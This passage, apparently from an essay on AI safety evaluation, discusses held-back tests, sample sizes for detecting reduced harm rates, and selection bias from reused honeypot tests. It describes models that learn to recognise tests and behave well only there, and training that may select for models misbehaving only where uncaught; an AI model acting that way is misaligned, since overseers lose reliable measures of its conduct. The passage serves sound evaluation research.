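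The check can also be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that training doesn't help the model recognise the held-back test. If model B had learned to recognise half of those cases and behaved perfectly in them, 40% of its original harm would remain in use instead of 20%. The two tests should therefore differ as much as possible, including in their format and the kind of temptation they offer. Several variants of one scenario make a poor held-back test even if no one has trained on them.

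Small gains also take a lot of data to confirm. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, detecting model B's drop from 10% to 2% in the held-back test takes about 135 cases before training and 135 after. Detecting model A's drop from 10% to 8% takes about 3,200 before and 3,200 after.

A held-back test becomes less useful each time it influences training. The honeypot tests were held back from the advice data, but Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on them, so the winning dataset's score may be partly due to selection. The separate audits are better evidence because they influenced that choice less. OpenAI describes a similar problem with misbehaviour found in real use. If developers turn each case they catch into a new test and train until the model passes it, they may keep selecting for models that misbehave only where no one catches them.
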